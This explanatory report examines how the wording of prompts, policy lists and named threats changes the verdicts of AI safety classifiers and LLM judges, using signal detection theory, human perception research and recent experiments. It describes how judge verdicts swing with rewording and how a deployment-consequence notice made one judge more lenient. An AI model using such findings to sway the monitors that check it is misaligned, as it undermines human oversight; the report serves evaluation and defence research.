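# How prompt framing, labels and expected threats change what safety classifiers detect

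## What does a safety classifier read, and how is a change in its verdicts measured?

A safety classifier is a model that labels content as harmful or harmless, or assigns it to a category of harm. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to check users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and they block or review whatever the classifier flags. Researchers use them to count how often a chatbot under test gives a harmful answer. Many safety classifiers are now language models, and their input usually includes instructions, a list of forbidden things and the words they must answer with, as well as the content to judge. Any of this text can influence the verdict, so two operators who run the same model on the same messages can get different results because they worded their prompts differently.

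Framing is wording or context that changes how content or the task is presented without changing the facts that should decide the verdict. Priming is the effect of earlier material, such as a named threat or an example, on how the model classifies what comes later. Operators have reason to want some priming, because a hint about current attacks might help a classifier catch them. But the hint might also make the classifier flag more of everything, or miss misuse that the hint doesn't name.

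### Four designs

A guard model is a safety classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs. Many guard models are trained on examples that their developers have labeled using a fixed taxonomy, or list of harm categories. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses six categories. These models work poorly for operators whose idea of harm differs from the list. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered, a problem far outside the usual categories of violence, weapons and self-harm.

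Policy-conditioned classifiers address this by reading their policy, the written rules that define a violation, at the time of use. Hoover and colleagues trained theirs on about 40,000 different policies, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes another such model. In *AdaGuard* (2026), even the meaning of the rule numbers depends on the policy supplied, so rule 3 may forbid refunds in one deployment and medical advice in the next. The distinction from fixed-taxonomy models is not sharp, since Llama Guard also takes its category list as part of the prompt and an operator can substitute another list. The two types differ mostly in the variety of policies used in training.

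An LLM judge is a general-purpose or specialised language model prompted to rate whether content is harmful, often for a benchmark. The set-up in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) is typical. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives a system prompt, a rubric that defines harm as specific, actionable information enabling the harmful behaviour, and the chatbot's response. It returns a verdict of "harmful" or "not_harmful" with a short rationale.

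Finally, some small classifiers read only the content. They have no instructions to reword, so framing can affect them only through the content itself. One example is Prompt-Guard-86M, which detects text that tries to hijack a chatbot's instructions. In the tests in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), it took 6 milliseconds per item, while a guard model with a billion parameters took 88. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests running small classifiers first to select the content that a slower one should examine. Some small classifiers read more than the content, however. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that reads the names of its tasks and labels in the same input as the text.

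### The parts of the prompt

The table below shows a schematic prompt in the order a classifier might read it. The wording is invented, but the parts follow the templates that Inan et al. and OpenAI recommend.

| Part | Schematic wording | How framing can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "You review messages sent to a chatbot. Decide whether the message violates the policy." | Calling the reviewer a senior safety expert; urging caution |
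| Policy or category list | "C1, violence: helping someone injure a person. C2, theft: helping someone take property." | Rewording a rule; moving an exception to the top; announcing which threat to expect |
| Examples | "'How do I hot-wire a stranger's car?' is unsafe. 'How does an immobiliser work?' is safe." | Drawing all the examples from one kind of misuse |
| Content | "The shed next door has a padlock. How would someone open it without the key?" | Adding a stated purpose, a polite preamble or an unrelated document |
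| Verdict labels | "Answer with one word: safe or unsafe." | Asking for "1" or "0", or for "Category 1" |

Designers try to keep these parts separate. *AdaGuard*, for example, places the policy in the system instruction and the material under review in a delimited region for untrusted text. The model still processes everything as one sequence, so it keeps the parts separate only as well as it was trained to.

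The classifier's score also comes from the verdict labels. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first output token, and Inan and colleagues use the probability that this token is "unsafe" as the score. An operator can then choose a threshold and flag every message that scores above it. A judge that only prints a word has an implicit threshold, the point at which "unsafe" becomes more likely than "safe". If a phrase in the instructions makes "unsafe" more likely for every message, harmful or not, it has much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

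Some changes to a prompt should change the verdict, and others should not. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) distinguishes the two using pairs of rules. Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" leaves the rule equally strict, so a changed verdict is an error. If the replacement is "should avoid", the rule is less strict and some verdicts should move from unsafe to safe. Whether two wordings are equivalent is a matter of judgement, so the study had three annotators check each pair on six points, including the rule's scope, its exceptions and who bears the burden of proof.

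### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose that a test set contains harmful and harmless items with known labels. The true-positive rate, also called recall, hit rate or detection rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Many papers condense these into F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

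F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 leaves out the harmless items that the classifier correctly let through, and it depends on the proportion of harmful items in the test set.

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when only the framing, label or policy changes. Researchers measure it with a paired test, in which the same classifier judges the same content under two prompts. The content is kept the same because, if each prompt were tested on different messages, the results might differ only because one set was harder to judge. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test a change in content, comparing verdicts on a query alone with verdicts on the same query plus harmless retrieved documents.

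A flip rate is easy to measure because it requires no correct labels, but for the same reason it does not measure accuracy. Where they have labels, She and colleagues therefore split flips into positive ones (from wrong to right) and negative ones (from right to wrong). The split matters because opposite flips cancel out in the totals. If a new prompt makes a classifier catch 50 harmful messages it used to miss and miss 50 it used to catch, 100 verdicts change but the true-positive rate stays the same.

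A verdict can flip even when the prompt stays the same. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, and even at temperature zero, request batching and hardware rounding can change the output. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the pair, which is enough noise that it could hide a real framing effect. Temperature zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. These judges were choosing the better of two closely matched answers, which is harder than most safety verdicts. When *Style Over Substance* (2026) repeated its runs of Llama Guard 4, a later version of the guard model, the verdicts were inconsistent on only 0.33% of inputs, which is small enough to hardly matter.

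Repeated runs are needed because a classifier's verdict can change even when the prompt doesn't. Weng and colleagues submit each prompt three times at temperature zero, count how often pairs of runs disagree, and subtract this "jitter" from the flip rate between two wordings. If rewording flips 9% of verdicts and repetition flips 3%, the excess flip rate is 6 percentage points. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) apply a similar distinction from psychological questionnaires to language models. Test-retest reliability is the consistency of results when the same form is given twice, and parallel-forms reliability is their consistency across two forms that ought to be equivalent. Not every study of judges measures both. Zhang, who kept the temperature at 0, acknowledges that the reported error bars reflect the choice of test items but not the judge's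 own randomness.

Flip rates also depend on how many items score near the threshold, where a small change in score can reverse the verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models on paraphrases. Fewer than 1% of verdicts flipped among items that a model had scored as confidently safe, compared with 24% to 83% among items with middling scores. A test set full of borderline cases will therefore make any classifier look fragile. Closeness to the threshold doesn't explain all the flips, however, because 36% to 75% of verdicts also flipped among items scored as confidently unsafe.

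### Threshold shift and discriminability

A new prompt can raise the true-positive rate in two ways. It may cause a threshold shift, which makes the classifier flag more content, both harmful and harmless. Or it may improve discriminability, which is how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless content, regardless of its threshold.

Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless messages and 2 for harmful ones. If it flags every message that scores above 1.0, it detects 84% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises detection to 93% but nearly doubles the false alarm rate, to 31%. If the threshold stays at 1.0 and a better prompt raises the mean score of harmful messages to 2.5, detection also rises to 93%, but the false alarm rate stays at 16%.

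| Case | Threshold | Mean harmful score | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 2.0 | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Lower threshold | 0.5 | 2.0 | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Better separation | 1.0 | 2.5 | 93% | 16% | 2.5 | −0.25 |

A paper that reports only the rise from 84% to 93% cannot tell its readers which of the two happened.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how observers pick out faint signals. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where H is the true-positive rate, FA the false-positive rate, and z the function that turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve:

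d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower value means the classifier flags more readily. In the last row of the table, c falls slightly even though the threshold is unchanged, because the midpoint has moved from 1.0 to 1.25. A change in c is therefore weak evidence that the threshold moved unless one also checks d′ and the false-alarm rate. The formulas also assume bell-shaped distributions of equal width, which real classifier scores may not have.

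Summary scores do not remove the ambiguity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's accuracy can change because it distinguishes good from bad better or because it flags more readily. F1 can even rise just because more messages are flagged. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the lower threshold in the example reduces F1 from 0.84 to 0.83. Where nine messages in ten are harmful, the same shift raises F1 from 0.91 to 0.95, although the classifier is no better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

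Prompt-Guard caught 90% of attacks in the main test set of *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection*. The study also included 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one context and malicious in another. Prompt-Guard labelled both halves correctly in only 9.2% of these pairs, because it flagged most of the harmless halves as well. A classifier that ignores context was bound to do poorly on such pairs, but the 90% detection rate doesn't measure how often Prompt-Guard flags harmless text.

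*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the decomposition to chat models, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. The study tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and every model had a lower c with the refusing-first prompts. Once the other factors were accounted for, prompt family explained 29% of the remaining variance in c and 8% in d′. Because refusing is a different task from classifying, and three of the models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, the result is only a reason to suspect threshold shifts in guard models.

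### Unlisted and unseen threats

An unlisted threat is a kind of misuse that the prompt or policy in use does not name. For example, if an operator's prompt lists only phishing and malware, requests for encouragement to self-harm are an unlisted threat, even if the classifier's training data contained thousands of them.

An unseen threat is a kind of misuse that was absent from the classifier's training data. The airline's refunds would be an unseen threat for a guard model trained only on violence, weapons and self-harm. If the airline adds a rule against refunds to the prompt, the threat is listed but still unseen.

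Unseen and unlisted threats call for different experiments. To test for unseen threats, researchers withhold material from training. Hoover and colleagues used no rule in both their training and test policies, and *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image classifiers, gives separate scores for policy families used in training and those held out. In both, the classifier is given the new rule when it decides. A test for unlisted threats keeps the model and the content fixed and removes the threat's name from the prompt.

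The instructions determine whether a classifier should flag a threat they don't list. Inan and colleagues want their model to consider only the categories it is given, so it should pass the message about self-harm if the list contains only phishing and malware. If the prompt asks the classifier to flag anything harmful and mentions phishing only as a current concern, passing the same message is a miss.

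## How do expectations change what people detect, and do language models show priming?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how expectations change what people notice. Their findings offer a way to predict how a classifier will respond when its prompt names a threat.

### Perceptual readiness

In *On Perceptual Readiness* (1957), the psychologist Jerome Bruner argued that to perceive something is to categorise it. A person may see a small white sphere as a baseball, an egg or a light bulb, depending partly on fit (how well the input matches the features of a category) and partly on accessibility (how easily the category comes to mind). Young and Fazio explain in *Attitude Accessibility as a Determinant of Object Construal and Evaluation* (2013) that people need less input to apply a more accessible category and accept a wider range of inputs as fitting it.

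Bruner thought that a category's accessibility depends on what people have learned to expect in their surroundings and on what they need or are looking for. For example, people recognise a sphere as a baseball more readily in a baseball stadium. Later research added that a category becomes more accessible when a person has used it often or recently. When two categories fit equally well, context can determine which one people use. Simply Psychology's *Perceptual Set* describes a 1955 experiment in which Bruner and Minturn briefly showed people an ambiguous character. Participants read it as the letter B when it appeared among letters and as the number 13 among numbers.

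In Bruner's theory, a very accessible category can mask others that fit the input just as well or better. A guard who expects burglars may assume that a man climbing through a window is a burglar, and never consider that he might live there and have lost his keys.

The same item often fits two categories, as yogurt is both a dairy product and a health food. Young and Fazio found that when they made people's attitudes to fitness easier to bring to mind, the healthiness of foods had more influence on their judgements about eating them. A message screened by a safety classifier can also fit two categories, such as a chemistry question and a step towards a weapon.

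### Is readiness a lower threshold or better discrimination?

Bruner's theory implies that an expected category gets more hits, but more hits can come from a lower threshold or from better discriminability (d′). Kahneman's *Attention and Perception*, a chapter of his book *Attention and Effort* (1973), attributes readiness to a lower threshold, meaning that a person needs less evidence to see something they expect. Attention to an object instead improves the information the person gets from it, which raises d′.

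Kahneman's clearest example is a photograph of a distorted room, taken from the one spot where the room casts exactly the same image as an ordinary rectangular room. Nothing in the photograph could distinguish the two rooms, so d′ is zero. Yet everyone sees a rectangular room and feels no doubt. Readiness alone determines what they see, so a threshold shift can change what people see as well as what they are willing to report.

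The same reasoning applies to words. People recognise common words from shorter or fainter presentations than rare words need. Kahneman borrows an analogy from the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who pictured every word as a test tube partly filled with water. Presenting a word adds water to its tube, and the fuller the tube, the more likely a person is to perceive the word. Common words could have an advantage because their tubes start fuller or because they receive more water. Broadbent and others concluded that the tubes start fuller. Their main evidence was that people who misread a word often report a common word in its place. Receiving more water when presented would not explain these errors, because the common word was not the one presented.

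The analogy also explains masking. If one tube starts nearly full, a little stray water can fill it before the tube for the word that was actually presented. The person therefore recognises the expected word more often but makes more errors on other words.

Kahneman adds that d′ also depends on whether the person has the relevant categories at all. A lifelong reader of Chinese will tell Chinese characters apart far better than an American who has never learned them, and lowering the American's threshold would not close that gap. In a prompt, a sentence that names a threat might hint at what is likely, or it might teach the classifier a distinction it could not otherwise draw.

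### Playing cards with the wrong colours

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, tested what happens when evidence against people's expectations is in plain view, unlike in the distorted room, which contains no such evidence. They showed 28 students playing cards through a tachistoscope, which displays images for a fraction of a second. Some cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared for 10 milliseconds at first, then for longer each time, up to a second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

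The students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise normal cards and 114 milliseconds to recognise trick cards. They recognised every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but they still failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards when shown them for a full second.

Their mistakes usually followed a pattern. All but one of the students at some point reported a trick card as an ordinary one, for example by calling a red six of spades the six of spades or the six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half the students reported in-between colours for the red trick cards, such as purple or a rusty black. Bruner and Postman had repainted all the red cards a slightly muddy red, which might have caused these reports, but only 15% of students reported in-between colours for the normal red cards. Sixteen students became confused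 for a time, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

Students recognised trick cards much faster once they had seen one. Those who saw a trick card before any other card needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it, and those who had seen only normal cards needed 420. The time fell to 230 milliseconds after one trick card and to 84 after two or three. Bruner and Postman acknowledge that the design mixed practice with expectation, but practice on normal cards gave no benefit, so practice with the equipment cannot be the main explanation.

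The experiment cannot fully separate a threshold shift from a change in discriminability, because it did not measure how often students wrongly reported a normal card as a trick card. But the errors were heavily biased towards the expected cards, the pattern that led Broadbent to a threshold explanation for common words.

### Rare, unexpected and loosely defined targets

Later experiments used tasks closer to security screening. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people also stopped searching sooner if they had found nothing. In a follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe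 and colleagues used signal detection analysis and found that rarity changed people's threshold for reporting a target but not their ability to tell whether one was present. Kahneman's chapter describes the same tendency in simpler tasks, where people say "yes" more readily when signals are frequent.

Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, found a threshold shift in the opposite direction, with people flagging more as targets became rare. They showed people a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When the share of blue dots fell from half to 6%, people began to call purple dots blue. Likewise, people began to judge neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare. Feedback may explain why the direction differs. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence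 on Perceptual Decisions*, found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after each trial whether they had been right, and more willing to report them when they got no feedback.

Attention is the main explanation for a well-known failure among radiologists. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at its location. Each radiologist had only one chance to see the gorilla, so the study can't be used to estimate a threshold or d′ for detecting it. But since the image was large and most of those who missed it had looked at it, they probably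 missed it because attending to nodules left little attention for anything else.

Radiologists are expected to report a broken rib even when the doctor who ordered the scan asked about pneumonia. *How Did I Miss That?* (Wolfe et al., 2017) modeled the problem of such incidental findings in the laboratory. People looked for three specific objects, such as one particular truck, and at the same time for anything in three broad categories, such as furniture or plants. They missed the broad targets much more often than the specific ones.

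All six targets were on the list, so the experiment compares precise descriptions with vague ones and does not show what happens to a target that nobody mentions. Miss rates alone do not identify the cause either, but one plausible explanation is that a specific object gives people more exact features to look for. *Pre-Activation Dynamics of Category-Specific Attentional Templates in Visual Search* describes how people searching for a category hold a mental template of it in working memory, which can become active before the target appears and help them identify it. A template for one particular truck can include its shape and colour, whereas a template for furniture has to cover chairs, lamps and wardrobes.

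### Which kinds of priming are reliable?

In the search experiments, people were told what to look for or learned from experience how often it appeared. Priming experiments use a weaker influence. People encounter a word or an idea, then do a task that seems largely unrelated to it. The evidence is much stronger for some kinds of priming than for others.

In semantic priming, people recognise a word faster after reading a related one, such as "nurse" after "doctor". Repetition priming is the same effect when the same word appears again. Both have been standard laboratory tools for decades, and researchers routinely reproduce them.

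Social priming is the claim that a passing cue changes how people judge others or behave. In an influential 1979 experiment, Srull and Wyer had some participants unscramble mostly hostile sentences and others mostly neutral ones. Everyone then read about a man whose behaviour was ambiguous. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. McCarthy and colleagues (2018) organised a replication with thousands of participants in more than 20 laboratories and found a difference of 0.08 points.

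Other social-priming results have failed to replicate. *Priming-shmiming*, a review of the field's history, notes that researchers now worry about the nature of priming effects in general, and recommends going back to the mechanisms that activate memories.

The Donald experiment resembles a safety classifier's task more than most priming studies do, because it tests whether exposure to hostile material makes an ambiguous case look hostile. Its failure is a reason to doubt any argument that classifiers must be easy to prime because people are. The search experiments are better evidence about people, and they concern explicit instructions and real differences in how often targets appear.

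### Repetition priming in language models

A language model's response to a word can depend on what came earlier in its input. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, measured this in 15 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and ran matching experiments on people. Seven of the models were base models, trained only to predict text, and eight were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow instructions.

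In the main experiment, the models labelled nouns as "living" or "nonliving". Each of 182 nouns came up four times, with between 1 and 15 other words in between. Ren and Wang scored each answer by its margin:

margin = log P(correct label) − log P(incorrect label)

The priming effect is the margin on a later appearance minus the margin on the first, so a positive value means repetition helped and a negative value means it interfered. By the fourth appearance, the average effect in the base models was between +5.04 and +6.89. If the margin uses natural logarithms, as is usual, repetition had multiplied the odds of the correct label by roughly 150 to 1,000.

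| Test | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word repeated | Strong help in all seven | Weaker help in most, interference in two | Responses sped up from 648 to 539 milliseconds |
| More words between repetitions | No effect | Help faded reliably in five of eight | Speed advantage faded |
| Earlier answers hidden | About 15% of the help remained | Interference in seven of eight | Not tested |
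| Labels swapped partway through | Reliable help in three of seven | No reliable help | Not tested |

Half of the nouns were living things and half were not. If repetition had only made the models more likely to answer "living", it would have improved their answers for living things such as tigers and worsened them for objects such as hammers, and the two effects would have largely cancelled out. The gains in the base models were therefore specific to each word and not the result of an overall threshold shift.

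The base models seem to have gained mainly from having the word and an answer to it together earlier in the text, rather than from becoming better at telling living things from objects. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots but left the words in place, most of the benefit vanished. They also disabled the ten attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier text, that were most closely linked to the effect. This reduced the effect in the base version of Llama 3 from +6.89 to +2.62, whereas disabling ten random heads reduced it only to +6.12. In the instruction-tuned version, disabling the selected heads made almost no difference.

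A second experiment used sentences with a missing word and gave a similar split. The base models gained more from earlier appearances of the word than the instruction-tuned models did, and their gains did not fade when other sentences came in between. People who had read the word once used it to fill a different gap 28.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% when they had not read it before.

The results for instruction-tuned models matter more for LLM judges, which have to follow written instructions, but they are also harder to predict. In the Qwen 2.5 family, repetition helped less as the models got larger, and it did harm in the 14-billion-parameter version. Ren and Wang cannot say which part of the further training is responsible, and their largest models are small by current standards. They also repeated the same word, whereas an operator who names "phishing" in a prompt wants to affect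 verdicts on messages that may never contain it.

### Noticing something and knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated detection from identification, which most priming experiments combine. They added a pattern of activation associated with a concept, such as bread, to the internal activity of two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" in this way, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A response counted as detection if the model claimed there had been an injection, and as identification if it also named the right concept.

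The model's side of the conversation usually contained the reply "Ok." before the question. In the priming condition, Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." The table gives the largest improvements they found for each model. The two Qwen3 results come from injections at different layers (stages of the model's processing).

| Model | Measure | Without priming | With priming |
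|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Detection | 22.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3 | Identification | 6.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | Detection | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | Identification | 8.1% | 17.4% |

Priming increased identification more than detection at every layer. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, even when the primed word appeared in the conversation. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual by one process and identify it by another.

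Part of the gap is unsurprising, because the prime was the answer to the identification question, so a model that had detected something odd only had to repeat a word from a few lines earlier. When the models had no such help and named the wrong concept, they tended to give one of the same few words, and 75% of Qwen3's wrong guesses were "apple". This resembles the people who misread a rare word as a common one, although "apple" is not a common word. The detection figures also need some caution, because an injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to strange questions. In a separate test at one setting, the altered Qwen3 agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

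The model here had to detect a change inside itself, whereas a safety classifier detects harm in a text, but the distinction between detecting something and naming it also applies to experiments on classifiers. If naming phishing in a prompt makes a guard model label more messages as phishing, the model may be catching messages it used to miss, or it may be giving a more specific label to messages it already flagged.

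### From people to classifiers

Bruner's theory gives predictions that researchers can test on a safety classifier, which neither Ren and Wang nor Lederman and Mahowald tested. If an operator adds a line to the prompt saying that phishing attacks are common this week, the classifier should flag phishing on weaker evidence. It should also flag more harmless messages that look like phishing, such as a bank's genuine notice about a password. Its decisions on messages that are clearly phishing or clearly harmless should change least, because accessibility matters most when a message's fit to the category is ambiguous. If the line works more like attention in Kahneman's account, the classifier should catch more phishing without the extra false alarms.

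Whether naming one threat masks others depends on what the classifier has to output. If it must choose a single category, expecting phishing could lead it to mislabel an investment scam as phishing. If it only answers "safe" or "unsafe", it would still flag the scam despite that confusion. Naming one threat would cause a miss only if it made the classifier more likely to judge other misuse harmless, or if the classifier took the named threat to be the only thing it should flag.

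That second possibility has no good parallel in the human experiments. The radiologists who missed the gorilla had not been told to ignore everything except nodules, but Llama Guard, for example, is meant to use only the categories on its list. A list can also supply definitions. If it explains a rule that was not covered in the classifier's training, it may improve discriminability, as learning to read Chinese does, but an expectation alone would not.

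The causes of human misses also apply poorly to classifiers. People in search experiments stop looking too soon and adjust to how often targets have appeared. A classifier processes the whole message every time and normally keeps nothing from one message to the next. A month with few harmful messages cannot change its threshold unless somebody retrains it, rewrites the prompt or includes past verdicts in the input. A person's lifetime of seeing ordinary playing cards is most like a classifier's training data, which an operator usually cannot alter.

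Priming may help or hurt a language model. In Ren and Wang's experiments, people's average performance always improved with repetition, but two of the eight instruction-tuned models did worse on words they had already classified. Naming a threat could similarly make some classifiers less likely to flag it.

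## Does rewording the classifier's instructions change its verdicts?

Besides naming a threat, operators may edit a classifier's instructions to rephrase the task, describe the classifier as an expert, or explain what its verdicts are for. These edits change some verdicts, mostly on content that is hard to classify. Ideally the verdicts would stay the same, because the edits don't alter the content or the definition of harm.

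### Twelve prompts for one judge

Zhang wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six of them told the judge to split each response into separate claims and to call the response harmful if any claim gave usable, dangerous information. The other six asked for one overall assessment. In each set of six, three prompts introduced the judge as a safety expert and three only described the task. The prompts otherwise differed only in wording. All 12 used the same definition of harm and the same two verdict words, so verdict names could not affect the comparison.

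The judge classified six chatbots' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a benchmark that covers chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, copyright, harassment and other harms. Each chatbot answered each request once, so the judge classified the same answers under all 12 prompts. The table shows the share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labelled harmful.

| Type of prompt | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
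|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, task only | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall, expert | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall, task only | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on the judge's prompt. Most of this difference came from rewording. In the first row, three prompts that Zhang regards as equivalent differed by up to 20.1 percentage points before rounding. Across the six chatbots, the average range was 13.4 points over all 12 prompts and 10.8 points within a single prompt type. The rate for GPT-4.1, which gave few answers that the judge considered harmful, varied by only 2.1 points.

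The differences the experiment was designed to test mattered less. The harmful rate averaged 13.6% for prompts that asked for an overall assessment and 10.7% for the claim-by-claim prompts. Introducing the judge as an expert lowered the rate from 12.9% to 11.4%.

For DeepSeek V3, the third wording gave the highest rate in every row. Zhang notes that the third expert prompts describe the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", which may have made it stricter, but the third task-only prompts show the same jump without mentioning a specialist. One of these, "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric", gave 37.5%. The second wording, "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", gave 20.3%, although "potential harmfulness" sounds like the easier standard to meet. Zhang prints these system prompts in full but only describes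 the messages that followed them, so differences in those messages may have contributed.

Rewording can also change which chatbot looks safer. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all six claim-by-claim prompts but slightly safer under two of the other six. A benchmark that used only one prompt would have reported only one of these orderings. DeepSeek V3, however, had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts.

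In a second analysis, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models. GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of answers harmful, MiniMax M2 8.6% and Sonnet 7.9%. GLM-5's higher rate could be due to the wording of its prompts rather than greater strictness, because it received only the third wordings, and Sonnet had labelled about 17% of answers harmful with those same prompts.

### Why the swing shows disagreement and not error

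No human labelled the answers in Zhang's experiment, so it can't show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth. It also can't show whether the third wording, which raised the harmful rate for most of the chatbots, lowered the judge's threshold or caught real harm that the other wordings missed.

Some of the disagreement must also be noise, because Zhang ran each prompt only once. The average Cohen's κ between two prompts was 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If both prompts flag about 12% of answers, they disagree on roughly 8% of all answers.

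In *Jagged Judges* (2026), Meta researchers measured how often verdicts change when nothing relevant has changed. They repeated the same prompt, added random characters to it, or swapped the order of two arguments. Nine models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts on average, and the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply a rate of about 3% to 5%. The test items were likely to leave a judge uncertain, so the rate on ordinary content is probably lower. Random changes at this rate may explain some of the disagreement between Zhang's prompts, but they mostly cancel out, so they can't explain a large rise that recurred with all four types of prompt.

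*Jagged Judges* avoids paraphrases because even a careful one can change the meaning of an instruction. Zhang describes no independent check that the wordings were equivalent, so some of the changed verdicts might be reasonable responses to small differences in meaning. Weng and colleagues did check, by having annotators compare each pair of rules.

### Most of the swing came from copyright

The size of the swing varied greatly by category. These figures pool the answers of all six chatbots.

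| Category | Requests | Average harmful rate | Swing across 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

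The zero for harassment doesn't show that verdicts on harassment are robust. The judge found almost no harmful answers in that category under any prompt, so there was little for a new wording to change. If the chatbots had refused every request, for example, even a much stricter judge would have had nothing to flag. The same problem affects the general harm category.

Cybercrime is a better comparison because its average harmful rate was close to copyright's, and its swing was less than a tenth as large. Copyright cases may be harder to judge. For example, it is unclear whether a close paraphrase of a protected text counts as actionable information under the prompts' definition of harm.

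Copyright requests made up a quarter of the benchmark. With all six chatbots pooled, the harmful rate ranged from about 6% to 18%, a difference of 12 points, and copyright could account for about 10 of them. An operator mainly worried about weapons or malware should therefore expect a much smaller effect.

The category figures are approximate because the tables in Zhang's preprint do not fully agree. The category averages imply an overall harmful rate of 9.4%, but the main results give 12.2%. An appendix also lists GLM-5's swing as 6.4 points instead of 18.6.

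### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested a different edit, adding a short notice about the consequences of the verdict. They collected 1,520 responses and kept them fixed. The set included safe answers, refusals, openly harmful responses and borderline ones. One borderline response accurately explains that bleach and ammonia release toxic vapour but leaves out safety advice.

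Three judge models labelled every response "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" under four system prompts. The baseline prompt was only "You are a helpful AI assistant." Each of the other three added a notice that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

The deployment notice had the largest effect. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench responses as unsafe without the notice and 23.3% with it. Gupta and colleagues had expected the notice to make judges stricter, since a mistaken "safe" could affect millions of people.

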